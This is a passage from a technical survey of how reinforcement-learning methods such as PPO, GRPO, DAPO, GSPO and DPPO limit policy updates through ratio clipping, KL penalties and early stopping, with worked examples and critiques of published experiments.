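Clipping limits how high the objective can go but not how low. If an action with an advantage of −1 has become more likely, a ratio of 1.3 gives −1.3 and a ratio of 40 gives −40. The gradient also grows in proportion to the ratio, because the gradient of $w$ is $w$ times the gradient of the log-probability. At a ratio of 40, the push against the action is 40 times as strong as at a ratio of 1, and one sample can dominate a minibatch. A small absolute change in probability can produce a ratio this large, such as a rise from 0.001 to 0.04.

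Dual clipping adds the floor. It comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained a system at Tencent to play one-on-one matches in the video game *Honor of Kings*. They collected data on a very large number of machines, so a batch could contain actions from policies quite different from the current one. For negative advantages they used

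$$\max\Big(\min\big(w\hat A,\; \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),\; c\hat A\Big),$$

with $c = 3$. An action with an advantage of −1 can then contribute no less than −3, and its gradient is live only for ratios between 0.8 and 3. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) had described a similar upper limit on the ratio two months earlier.

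The floor has a cost. It removes the correction from precisely those bad actions whose probability has risen the most.

The evidence that dual clipping helps is mixed. Ye and colleagues' system won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but they did not report testing it without dual clipping. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) made that comparison and found dual clipping only slightly better than the original objective.

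Developers of language models have since adopted the idea. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on computers spread around the world. During development, spikes in the loss and gradient caused models to collapse, and the developers traced many of them to the missing floor. They capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages and reported that training became much more stable, although gradients still gradually increased in the larger models. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses dual clipping to train agents that operate websites.

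Liu and Chen (2026) ran a more direct test in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several clipping rules and sampled 64 answers to each test problem. In the GRPO run, only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no floor | 34.5% | 59.4% |
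| Dual clipping, $c = 3$ | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| Ratio capped at 1.2 for negative advantages | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 for all samples | 38.3% | 70.3% |

Liu and Chen attribute GRPO's weaker results to the few extreme ratios. This is doubtful, because dual clipping at 3 also limits those ratios and barely helped in their own results. The gain more likely came from tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3.

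The best rule in the table is the clipped term without the minimum, so it loses the corrections that the minimum is meant to preserve. This is some evidence that those corrections can do more harm than good in GRPO, where every token in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, including tokens from sound steps. But the experiment used a single random seed, and the only other model Liu and Chen trained was even smaller.

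### A penalty that adjusts itself

The PPO paper also proposed a second way to limit each update, which subtracts a KL penalty instead of clipping:

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[w\hat A - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Unlike a reference penalty, this one measures distance from the sampling policy.

One value of $\beta$ rarely suits a whole training run, so the algorithm adjusts it after each update by comparing the average KL divergence $d$ with a target. It halves $\beta$ if $d$ is below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles $\beta$ if $d$ is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01 nats, a divergence of 0.005 would halve $\beta$, 0.02 would double it, and anything between about 0.0067 and 0.015 would leave it unchanged.

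The new coefficient applies only to the next update. TRPO's line search shortens a step that goes too far, but this method keeps the step and raises $\beta$, which should make the next one smaller. The adjustment is fairly coarse. Under the quadratic approximation that TRPO uses, doubling $\beta$ halves the best step and cuts its KL divergence to a quarter, so an update of 0.02 nats would be followed by one of 0.005 if nothing else changed. Schulman and colleagues found that updates far from the target KL divergence were rare and that the exact factors of 1.5 and 2 made little difference.

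### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared the two methods on the same seven simulated robotics tasks. They trained each version for one million steps with three random seeds per task, and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes. As before, they scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores |
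|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every method of limiting policy change scored far higher than using no limit. The evidence that clipping works better than a penalty is weaker. The best clipping score is 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty score, but changing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the clipping score by 0.12, which puts it below the best score for either penalty. The paper gives no error bars for these averages, and the researchers chose the best settings on the same tasks they used for the comparison.

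*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* made clipping its main method and tested it on robotics tasks and Atari games. Clipping beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of the robotics tasks. PPO also earned the highest average reward over all of training in 30 of the 49 Atari games, which suggests that it learned quickly. Over the last 100 episodes, however, a more complicated algorithm called ACER had the highest average reward in 28 games and PPO in 19.

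Later comparisons of clipping and KL penalties gave mixed results. According to Colletti and Holzinger, some again found that clipping does better on simulated robots, while Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt found in 2020 that a KL penalty did as well or better outside the standard robotics setting.

### Clipping as a penalty

Colletti and Holzinger argue that the two methods are more similar than these comparisons assume. They prove that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a KL-penalised surrogate in which each sample has its own coefficient.

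The proof starts from an estimate of the KL divergence, the average of $\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the sampled actions. Only the second term depends on the current parameters, so subtracting $\beta$ times this estimate adds $\beta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to each sample's objective. The gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla w / w$, so the sample's total gradient is

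$$\left(\hat A + \frac{\beta}{w}\right)\nabla w.$$

Setting $\beta = -w\hat A$ makes the bracket zero. The equivalent surrogate uses this value for samples whose gradient clipping would remove, and $\beta = 0$ for all others. For a good action ($\hat A = 1$) at a ratio of 1.3, $\beta$ is −1.3 and the bracket is 1 − 1.3/1.3 = 0. For a bad action ($\hat A = -1$) at 0.7, $\beta$ is 0.7 and the bracket is −1 + 0.7/0.7 = 0. For a bad action at 1.3, $\beta$ is 0 and the full gradient remains. The algorithm recalculates each sample's $\beta$ at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

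Colletti and Holzinger trained both versions on seven tasks and got identical average returns. Since the gradients are equal by construction, the match mainly confirms that the code was correct. Their comparison with ordinary penalties, which use one coefficient for the whole batch, is more informative. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping averaged a return of 2,193, compared with 159 for the adaptive penalty and 16 for the fixed one. On a humanoid robot, the averages were 660, 553 and 342, in the same order. On most of the other tasks, the penalties did about as well as clipping.

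The researchers attribute the gap to the use of a single coefficient. If it is large enough to restrain a few samples whose ratios have moved too far, it also holds back the many whose ratios have hardly moved. This is plausible, but they tuned the coefficients on only three of the easier tasks, so better settings might have narrowed the gap on Ant and the humanoid.

The theorem shows that "clipping or penalty" is a misleading choice. The algorithms differ in how strongly they hold back each sample and when they start, with many options in between. For example, a coefficient could grow gradually near the edge of the range instead of switching on at once.

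The theorem does not show that clipping controls the KL divergence. A separate coefficient for each sample can scale its gradient to any size, so a KL surrogate could reproduce many other rules too. The coefficient is also negative for a good action whose ratio is too high, whereas a true KL penalty always has a positive one. Colletti and Holzinger give a version that is easier to interpret, which subtracts the excess ratio times the advantage from the ordinary surrogate. An action with ratio 1.3 and advantage 1 then contributes 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2. The subtracted term cancels any further gain but never exceeds it, while a true KL penalty grows faster as the policy moves away and eventually pulls it back.

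## How far a policy can move despite clipping

Clipping removes a sample's own gradient for pushing its ratio further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but updates from the rest of the batch can still change that sample's probability. Ratios therefore regularly end up outside the range.

### How ratios leave the range

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, however large that step is. Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with probability 0.5 each, its only parameter is the log-odds of A, and A has an advantage of 1. The gradient of A's objective is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.5 and A's ratio rises to 1.24. With a step size of 10, A's probability rises to 0.993 and its ratio to 1.99. Clipping removes A's gradient on the second step, but it doesn't bring the probability back down from 0.993. Rare actions overshoot the clipping range more easily.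 If A starts with a probability of 0.01, a step size of 1 takes its ratio to about 2.6.

A ratio can also keep growing after clipping has removed its sample's gradient, because all the samples share the same parameters. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of action A in two situations and changes them twice as fast in the first as in the second. In both, A has a positive advantage and starts with a probability of 0.5. The first ratio reaches the clipping limit of 1.2 sooner and its sample stops contributing a gradient, but the second sample's gradient keeps increasing the parameter. By the time the second ratio reaches 1.2, the first is at 1.38.

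*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* gives the general condition as a theorem. Let $w_t$ be the ratio of a sample whose gradient clipping has already removed, and let $\hat L^{\text{CLIP}}$ be the average clipped objective over the batch. If

$$\big\langle \nabla \hat L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta),\; \nabla w_t(\theta)\big\rangle\, \hat A_t > 0,$$

then any small enough gradient step moves $w_t$ even further from 1. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree. Here it equals the rate at which $w_t$ changes as the parameters follow the batch's gradient. The condition therefore holds whenever the other samples happen to push a good action's ratio up or a bad action's ratio down.

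Momentum can have the same effect. Adam, the most common optimiser, steps along a running average of past gradients and usually keeps 90% of the old average at each step. If a steady gradient drops to zero, the parameters still move about as far as they would in nine more ordinary steps.

The theorem's condition held for 25% to 45% of 1 million samples from simulated robotics tasks, depending on the task. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks. On three tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping range when training on a batch ended.

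### What a bounded ratio leaves free

Even keeping a sampled action's ratio inside the range would not limit the KL divergence, because the ratio reflects only the change in that action's probability. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and samples the first. An update then leaves the first probability at 0.5 but moves the others to 0.001 and 0.499. The ratio is 1, but the KL divergence is 1.21 nats. Each further tenfold cut in the second action's probability adds about 0.58 nats, so the divergence has no upper bound.

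A second theorem in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* states this for any policy with at least three actions:

$$\sup_{\theta:\; 1-\epsilon\,\le\, w_t(\theta)\,\le\, 1+\epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big) = \infty.$$

The theorem also covers Gaussian policies, which are common for continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. The ratio then compares probability densities. Suppose the policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and samples the action 0. If an update shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 and moves the mean to 0.215, the density at 0 stays almost the same, so the ratio is about 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is about 49.5 nats.

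*Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is an extreme case because it considers a single sample, while training uses large batches. The average of $|w-1|$ over the sampling policy's states and actions is exactly twice the average total variation. Small ratio deviations across a large batch are therefore good evidence that the policy has changed little on average. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for individual states: if every possible action's ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation is at most 0.2. Applying the averaging identity within the state lowers this bound to 0.1.

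The optimiser trains on the same samples that supply the ratios, so it could in principle keep those ratios close to 1 while changing other probabilities much more. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured ratios and KL divergences for a simulated humanoid robot on both the training samples and a held-out set. The results were similar, so the theorem seems to describe a possible failure more than a typical one.

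### Small averages and large extremes

In the same experiment, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping range, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. The average can stay small because a few extreme ratios have little effect on it. Raising one action's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 gives a ratio of 4 but a KL divergence of only 0.0016 nats.

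Clipping may not be the only reason for the small average. Engstrom and colleagues also ran a stripped-down PPO that kept the clipping but left out other details of the standard implementation, such as rescaling rewards and observations, initialising the networks in a particular way and reducing the learning rate during training. The KL divergence tended to rise throughout training in this version, whereas in standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

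The details also affected the reward. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each of these averages:

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

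Adding the implementation details to TRPO raised its reward by 259, 423 and 444 on the three tasks. Switching from TRPO to PPO without those details changed the reward by only −56, 99 and 88. With the details, PPO scored higher on the first two tasks, but TRPO scored 224 higher on the humanoid. Much of PPO's lead in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from its implementation rather than from clipping.

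The researchers concluded that PPO does about as well without clipping. This slightly overstates how well it does, since removing clipping lowered the score on the walker task by 425 points, and the version without clipping also benefited from a search over which implementation details to use.

By contrast, *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that widening the clipping range to $\epsilon = 0.6$ or removing clipping made training fail on all of its simulated robotics tasks. With the wider range, the largest KL divergence in a batch could reach 40 nats.

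Different learning rates probably explain much of the disagreement. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping, they selected policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than for standard PPO. The other experiments appear to have kept the usual rate of 0.0003. If so, clipping is mainly a way to take larger steps safely rather than a requirement for stable training.

### Other ways to limit an update

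The learning rate sets the scale of each gradient step, and developers often reduce it towards zero during training. Gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping, shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a cap. The cap was 0.5 in the standard implementation that Engstrom and colleagues describe. The number of updates per batch also matters, because each extra pass over the batch can move the ratios further.

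Sun and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate during training does not always keep probability ratios within the clipping range. They trained Ant, the four-legged robot, with a clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5, and spread further when the algorithm made more passes over each batch.

A simple remedy is to stop updating on a batch once the policy has moved too far. After each pass, the algorithm uses the stored and current log-probabilities to estimate the KL divergence between the old and current policies. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it discards the batch and collects new data. Spinning Up, OpenAI's educational code library, includes this check in its PPO implementation. With a threshold of 0.01 nats, this version did much better than ordinary PPO on four of Sun and colleagues' robotics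 tasks.

Sun and colleagues then removed clipping and stopped updating the policy when the average of $|w-1|$ exceeded 0.25. This also beat PPO by a wide margin on four tasks. Both kinds of early stopping kept the ratios bounded on the tasks where they were compared. An average deviation of 0.25 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.031 nats, so the second rule allows larger updates than the KL threshold of 0.01. Each result is an average of only five runs.

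Early stopping does not set a hard limit either, because the algorithm runs the check only after a pass has finished and keeps any overshoot from that pass.

Xie and colleagues instead pull samples back when they leave the range. They replace the clipped objective with

$$w\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(w-1)^2.$$

For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective's slope is 1 at a ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. The objective therefore peaks at the upper edge of the range, whereas PPO's goes flat there. For an action with a negative advantage, the peak is at 0.8.

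The researchers tested this method, simple policy optimization (SPO), on six simulated robotics tasks. For each run they recorded the largest batch average of $|w-1|$ during training. With three-layer policy networks, PPO's figure was below 0.23 on four tasks but above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it ranged from 113 to 4,019. SPO's figure stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Controlling the ratios did not always produce a better policy. SPO earned more reward than PPO on all six tasks when the networks had seven layers, but PPO earned more on three of the six when they had three layers. The researchers left the other settings unchanged when they made the networks deeper, so a lower learning rate might have helped PPO considerably.

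*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* had earlier proposed combining clipping with a KL penalty. The penalty applies to a sample only when the KL divergence in its state has passed a threshold and the policy change has improved that sample's objective. Average reward rose from 3,276 to 4,085 on the walker and from 2,849 to 3,264 on the hopper, but fell from 100 to 94 on a swimming task. These results support adding a penalty that pulls the policy back, although the benefit depends on the task.

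### When every ratio is 1

In PPO and GRPO, the ratio corrects for old data and also decides when to clip. The gradient from one token is

$$m_t\, w_t\, \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 if clipping has removed the sample and 1 otherwise. The factor $w_t$ is the correction from importance sampling.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the two factors separately. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They made two updates per batch and trained for 300 steps.

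Setting $w_t$ to 1 while keeping the clipping had little effect on stability and made learning only slightly worse. Removing the clipping while keeping $w_t$ made training unstable. Setting $w_t$ to 1 was also harmless in two GRPO variants, DAPO and GSPO. This makes sense when each batch supplies only a few updates, because most ratios are still close to 1, so including $w_t$ makes little difference. It would probably matter more with older data.

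Removing clipping was not always harmful. Dr. GRPO is a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its final reward on Countdown was 0.74 in the standard version, 0.73 without clipping and 0.71 without the correction.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Dr. GRPO's stability to its smaller updates. A lone success among sixteen responses has an advantage of 3.87 in GRPO but only 0.94 in Dr. GRPO. Smaller updates seem to be an incomplete explanation, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all of them equally would change little. The relative weights of the responses may matter more. GRPO gives a lone success almost four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, while Dr. GRPO gives it less than twice as much.

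The researchers also tried making only one update per batch. The data then always come from the current policy, which should make this the safest way to train, but every ratio is 1, so clipping never acts. In an 800-step run on Countdown, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, while the policy moved far from the reference model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also got much worse late in its run.

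Old data cannot explain these collapses, because GRPO remained stable on Countdown for 800 steps with 16 updates per batch, when the data were much older but clipping could act. Small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, covered later, may have contributed to the collapses.

Adding a penalty for departing from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Zhang and colleagues tried only this coefficient, which may have been too small. In another experiment, they used an objective with neither ratios nor clipping. Training collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilised it.

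The proposed solution is a likelihood gate. Before each update, the algorithm computes the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the current policy. If the average is above −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86), the response contributes no gradient. The gate doesn't use probabilities from the sampling policy, so it still works with one update per batch.

A theorem about small changes motivates the gate. Changing an outcome's probability from $p$ to $p+\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least about

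$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Changing a response's probability by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats if its initial probability $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.0026 nats if $p$ is 0.98. Zhang and colleagues infer that updates on very likely responses are the most dangerous.

The inference is questionable because gradient steps do not change all probabilities by equal amounts. The same change in log-odds moves a probability near 1 much less than one near 0.5. A change of 0.1 in log-odds produces a KL divergence of about 0.0013 nats at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.98$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the raw gradients are small for very likely tokens, but argue that Adam's rescaling can still move those tokens' probabilities.

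The experiments are better evidence for the gate than the theorem is. With the gate, training with one update per batch remained stable for all 800 steps. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Training also collapsed when the gate dropped only likely responses with positive advantages, or let some likely responses through at random. With several updates per batch, the gate did about as well as GRPO on mathematics. The average scores were 26.0 and 25.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 and 33.0 for the smaller one. Training was also about 18% faster than with a standard implementation that recomputes the old probabilities.

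The gate does not measure how far the policy has moved, although Zhang and colleagues call it a soft trust region. It would drop a very likely response even if the policy had not changed. It may work by preventing overconfidence, since the policy kept more randomness in its responses than under GRPO. It may also protect correct steps in failed answers. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of training tokens. About half of these had an advantage of zero and would have had no effect, but most of the rest had negative advantages. The tests covered only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, so larger models may behave differently.

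### Many small steps in one direction

The earlier example of ten small updates showed that drift can build up even when each update stays within a limit. A Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ shows how quickly this can happen. If its mean moves by $\Delta$, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A step with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats moves the mean by $\sqrt{0.02}\,\sigma$, or about $0.141\sigma$. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by $14.1\sigma$. KL divergence grows with the square of this distance, so the final policy is 100 nats from the starting policy, although the separate steps add up to only 1 nat.

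The direction of the steps strongly affects how far the policy moves. If each step went left or right at random, the expected KL divergence after 100 steps would be only 1 nat. If larger actions consistently earned higher rewards, each step would push the mean in the same direction.

Each step would look small. About 85% of sampled actions would have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and every update would fall within TRPO's usual KL limit of 0.01 nats. By the end, however, the density at the starting policy's mean, originally its most likely action, would have fallen by a factor of about $10^{43}$.

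## Clipping token probabilities in language models

A language model samples each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, most of which have tiny probabilities. A fixed clipping range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, limits the relative change in each token's probability, so common tokens can gain or lose a lot of probability in one batch, but rare tokens can gain hardly any.

### Rare and common tokens

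Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two changes in token probability. The first raises a rare token from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, which is far outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The second lowers a common token from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 0.81, which is just inside the range. Yet the second change moves 0.19 of the probability, about 19 times as much as the first. Clipping removes the rare token's gradient once its probability passes 0.00012, but the common token keeps its gradient until its probability drops below 0.792.

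KL divergence shows the same imbalance. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approximates a token's contribution to the divergence as $\tfrac12 p(w-1)^2$, where $p$ is its probability under the sampling policy and $w$ is its ratio. At a ratio of 1.2, this is 0.016 nats for a token with a probability of 0.8 and 0.0002 nats for one with a probability of 0.01. The approximation understates the difference between the two tokens because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which must lose the probability that the token gains. If the other tokens' probabilities all shrink by the same factor, the exact divergences are 0.176 and 0.00018 nats, almost 1,000 times as large for the more probable token.

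The probability ratio $w$ of a single sampled token is a very noisy measure of how far the policy has moved. Half the average of $|w-1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy equals the total variation, but PPO clips each sampled token's ratio separately. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the others shrink in proportion, the total variation is 0.0099. On average, one draw in 10,000 picks the rare token and gives an estimate of 49.5, while the other draws each give about 0.005.

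Any particular rare token is seldom sampled, but there are so many rare tokens that almost every response sampled in training contains some. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model, or about 78 in a 1,000-token response.

### Entropy and exploration

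Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the average of $-\log p$ over choices sampled from the policy. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give about 0.10. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same response every time, so it rarely finds a better one.

Clipping can raise or lower entropy. The upper bound can lower it by slowing the rise of rare tokens that succeed. If a ratio never exceeded 1.2, a token would need at least 26 batches to rise from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, while a token at 0.8 could reach 0.96 in one batch. The lower bound tends to keep entropy up because it limits how quickly training can suppress unsuccessful alternatives. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an argument by Park and colleagues that the upper bound has the stronger effect when the clipping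 range is symmetric, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect while training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With ordinary clipping, about 60% of the tokens clipped in the first 50 steps had a probability below 0.2 and hit the upper bound. Entropy fell sharply during the same period. It ended at about 0.02, compared with 0.2 under a method that almost never clipped such tokens. The timing fits the explanation, although many other things change early in training.

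Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "However", which can mark a turn in an argument. The researchers conclude that clipping interferes with tokens important for reasoning. The lists are weak evidence for this because they rank tokens by raw counts. "The" and the comma also rank near the top, probably because they are common in any text. A better test would compare how often each token was clipped with how often it occurred.

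### Adjusting the ratio rule

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Clip-Higher, which raises the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower bound at 0.8 because lowering it could let training push tokens' probabilities to zero. Tokens outside the range still lose their gradient, as in PPO.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which had 30 problems. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Clip-Higher kept the entropy from collapsing and raised the score from 36% to 38%. The complete method, which also drops the reference penalty, reached 50%, so Clip-Higher accounts for only a small part of DAPO's improvement, at least when added at that point.

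This is to be expected, since the upper bound on the ratio rises only from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes at least 19 batches instead of 26. For a token at 0.8, however, the upper bound no longer has any effect, because 0.8 × 1.28 is more than 1.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), instead gave each response a single ratio, normalised for length:

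$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

The response's ratio $s$ is the geometric mean of its $T$ token ratios. A 1,000-token response in which every token has a ratio of 1.01 therefore has a ratio of 1.01, whereas the product of its token ratios is about 21,000. If $s$ rises too far when the advantage is positive, or falls too far when it is negative, the whole response loses its gradient. Otherwise every token keeps its gradient, weighted by $s$.

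Averaging makes the ratios much less variable, so GSPO needs a far narrower clipping range, which the researchers set at 0.9997 to 1.0004. They reported that GSPO learned more efficiently than GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. This is good evidence that clipping more tokens doesn't necessarily slow learning.

However, GSPO does not solve the rare-token problem. If one token's probability in a 1,000-token response rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the response ratio is 1.0046, which is well outside the clipping range. If the only change is a token's probability falling from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.9998, which is inside the range. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel, so a response may stay within the range after large changes to individual tokens.

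### Limiting the probability moved

Qi and colleagues' divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) replaces the ratio test with an estimate of how far the whole next-token distribution has moved. It masks a token, removing its gradient, when the estimated divergence exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. As in PPO, updates that move the probability back toward its old value are still allowed.

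Computing the exact divergence would require storing the probability of every vocabulary token at every position. DPPO offers two cheaper estimates. The binary estimate treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single group. Its total variation is simply

$$D_t^{\text{bin}} = \big|\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big|.$$

The rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 then counts as 0.0099 and the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as 0.19. The top-K estimate tracks the $K$ most likely tokens under the sampling policy, plus the sampled token, and groups all the others together. Qi and colleagues set $K$ to 20, the most their generation software could return. In one run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so the grouped tokens held very little.

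Both estimates can understate the true divergence, but neither can exceed it. In the earlier three-action example, the binary estimate is zero because the sampled action stayed at 0.5, even though the other two moved from 0.25 each to 0.001 and 0.499. A top-K estimate that includes all three actions gives the correct total variation of 0.249.

To test whether limits on rare tokens slow learning, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and Clip-Higher, then removed the clipping bounds for tokens whose sampling probability was below 0.1. The reward rose substantially faster, and removing both bounds worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but did little to speed up learning. Removing only the lower bound made learning faster at first, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell.

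This result complicates the case for Clip-Higher. If the main problem were that the probabilities of successful rare tokens could not rise quickly enough, removing the upper bound should have helped more. Much of the gain in speed seems to have come from reducing the probabilities of unsuccessful rare tokens faster, while removing the upper bound helped to preserve entropy. The experiment used one small model, so the balance may differ in other settings.

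Qi and colleagues then ran five larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems, using models with 8 billion or 30 billion parameters. The larger ones were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, sampling 32 answers per problem. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and had higher final scores in all five experiments. GRPO collapsed in one of them. The top-K estimate did no better than the binary one, so the changes that the binary estimate misses seem to matter little in practice.

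The results are consistent across settings, which is encouraging, but the paper presents them as learning curves that each appear to come from a single run. Three of the five experiments also started from the same base model.

The thresholds also cast doubt on part of the explanation. In four of the five experiments, the total-variation version used a threshold of 0.2. This would allow the researchers' own example of a dangerous change, from 0.99 to 0.80, because the probability moves by only 0.19. The threshold is never stricter than PPO's lower bound of 0.8, since a 20% fall can't lower a probability by more than 0.2. It is stricter than the baseline's upper bound of 1.27 only for tokens that start with a probability between about 0.74 and 0.80. This version's advantage must therefore come almost entirely from looser limits on less likely tokens.

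Stricter limits on common tokens may still help. DPPO's KL version, with a threshold of 0.05 nats, stops a token's fall from 0.99 at about 0.92, and it also beat GRPO in the large experiments. BandPO provides a more direct test. It asks how far a token's probability could rise or fall if the whole distribution stayed within a KL divergence of $\delta$. The change in one token produces the smallest divergence when all the others grow or shrink by the same factor, so the highest and lowest permitted probabilities $q$ are the two solutions of

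$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}=\delta.$$

The left side equals DPPO's binary KL estimate. Both papers mainly use $\delta = 0.05$, so the two methods stop the same updates if they measure divergence between the same policies. BandPO's experiments can therefore also serve as evidence about DPPO's KL version.

Cai and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their method, Riemannian isometric policy optimization (RIPO), requires $|w-1|\le\sqrt{\delta/p}$. Cai and colleagues report improvements of up to 60% over GRPO's score on the 2024 AIME. The limits differ most for rare tokens:

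| Change in probability | PPO | DAPO | DPPO, total variation 0.2 | BandPO, KL 0.05 | RIPO, $\delta$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value from 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.0015 |
| Highest value from 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| Highest value from 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Lowest value from 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

These are the points where a token loses its gradient, not hard limits on its probability.

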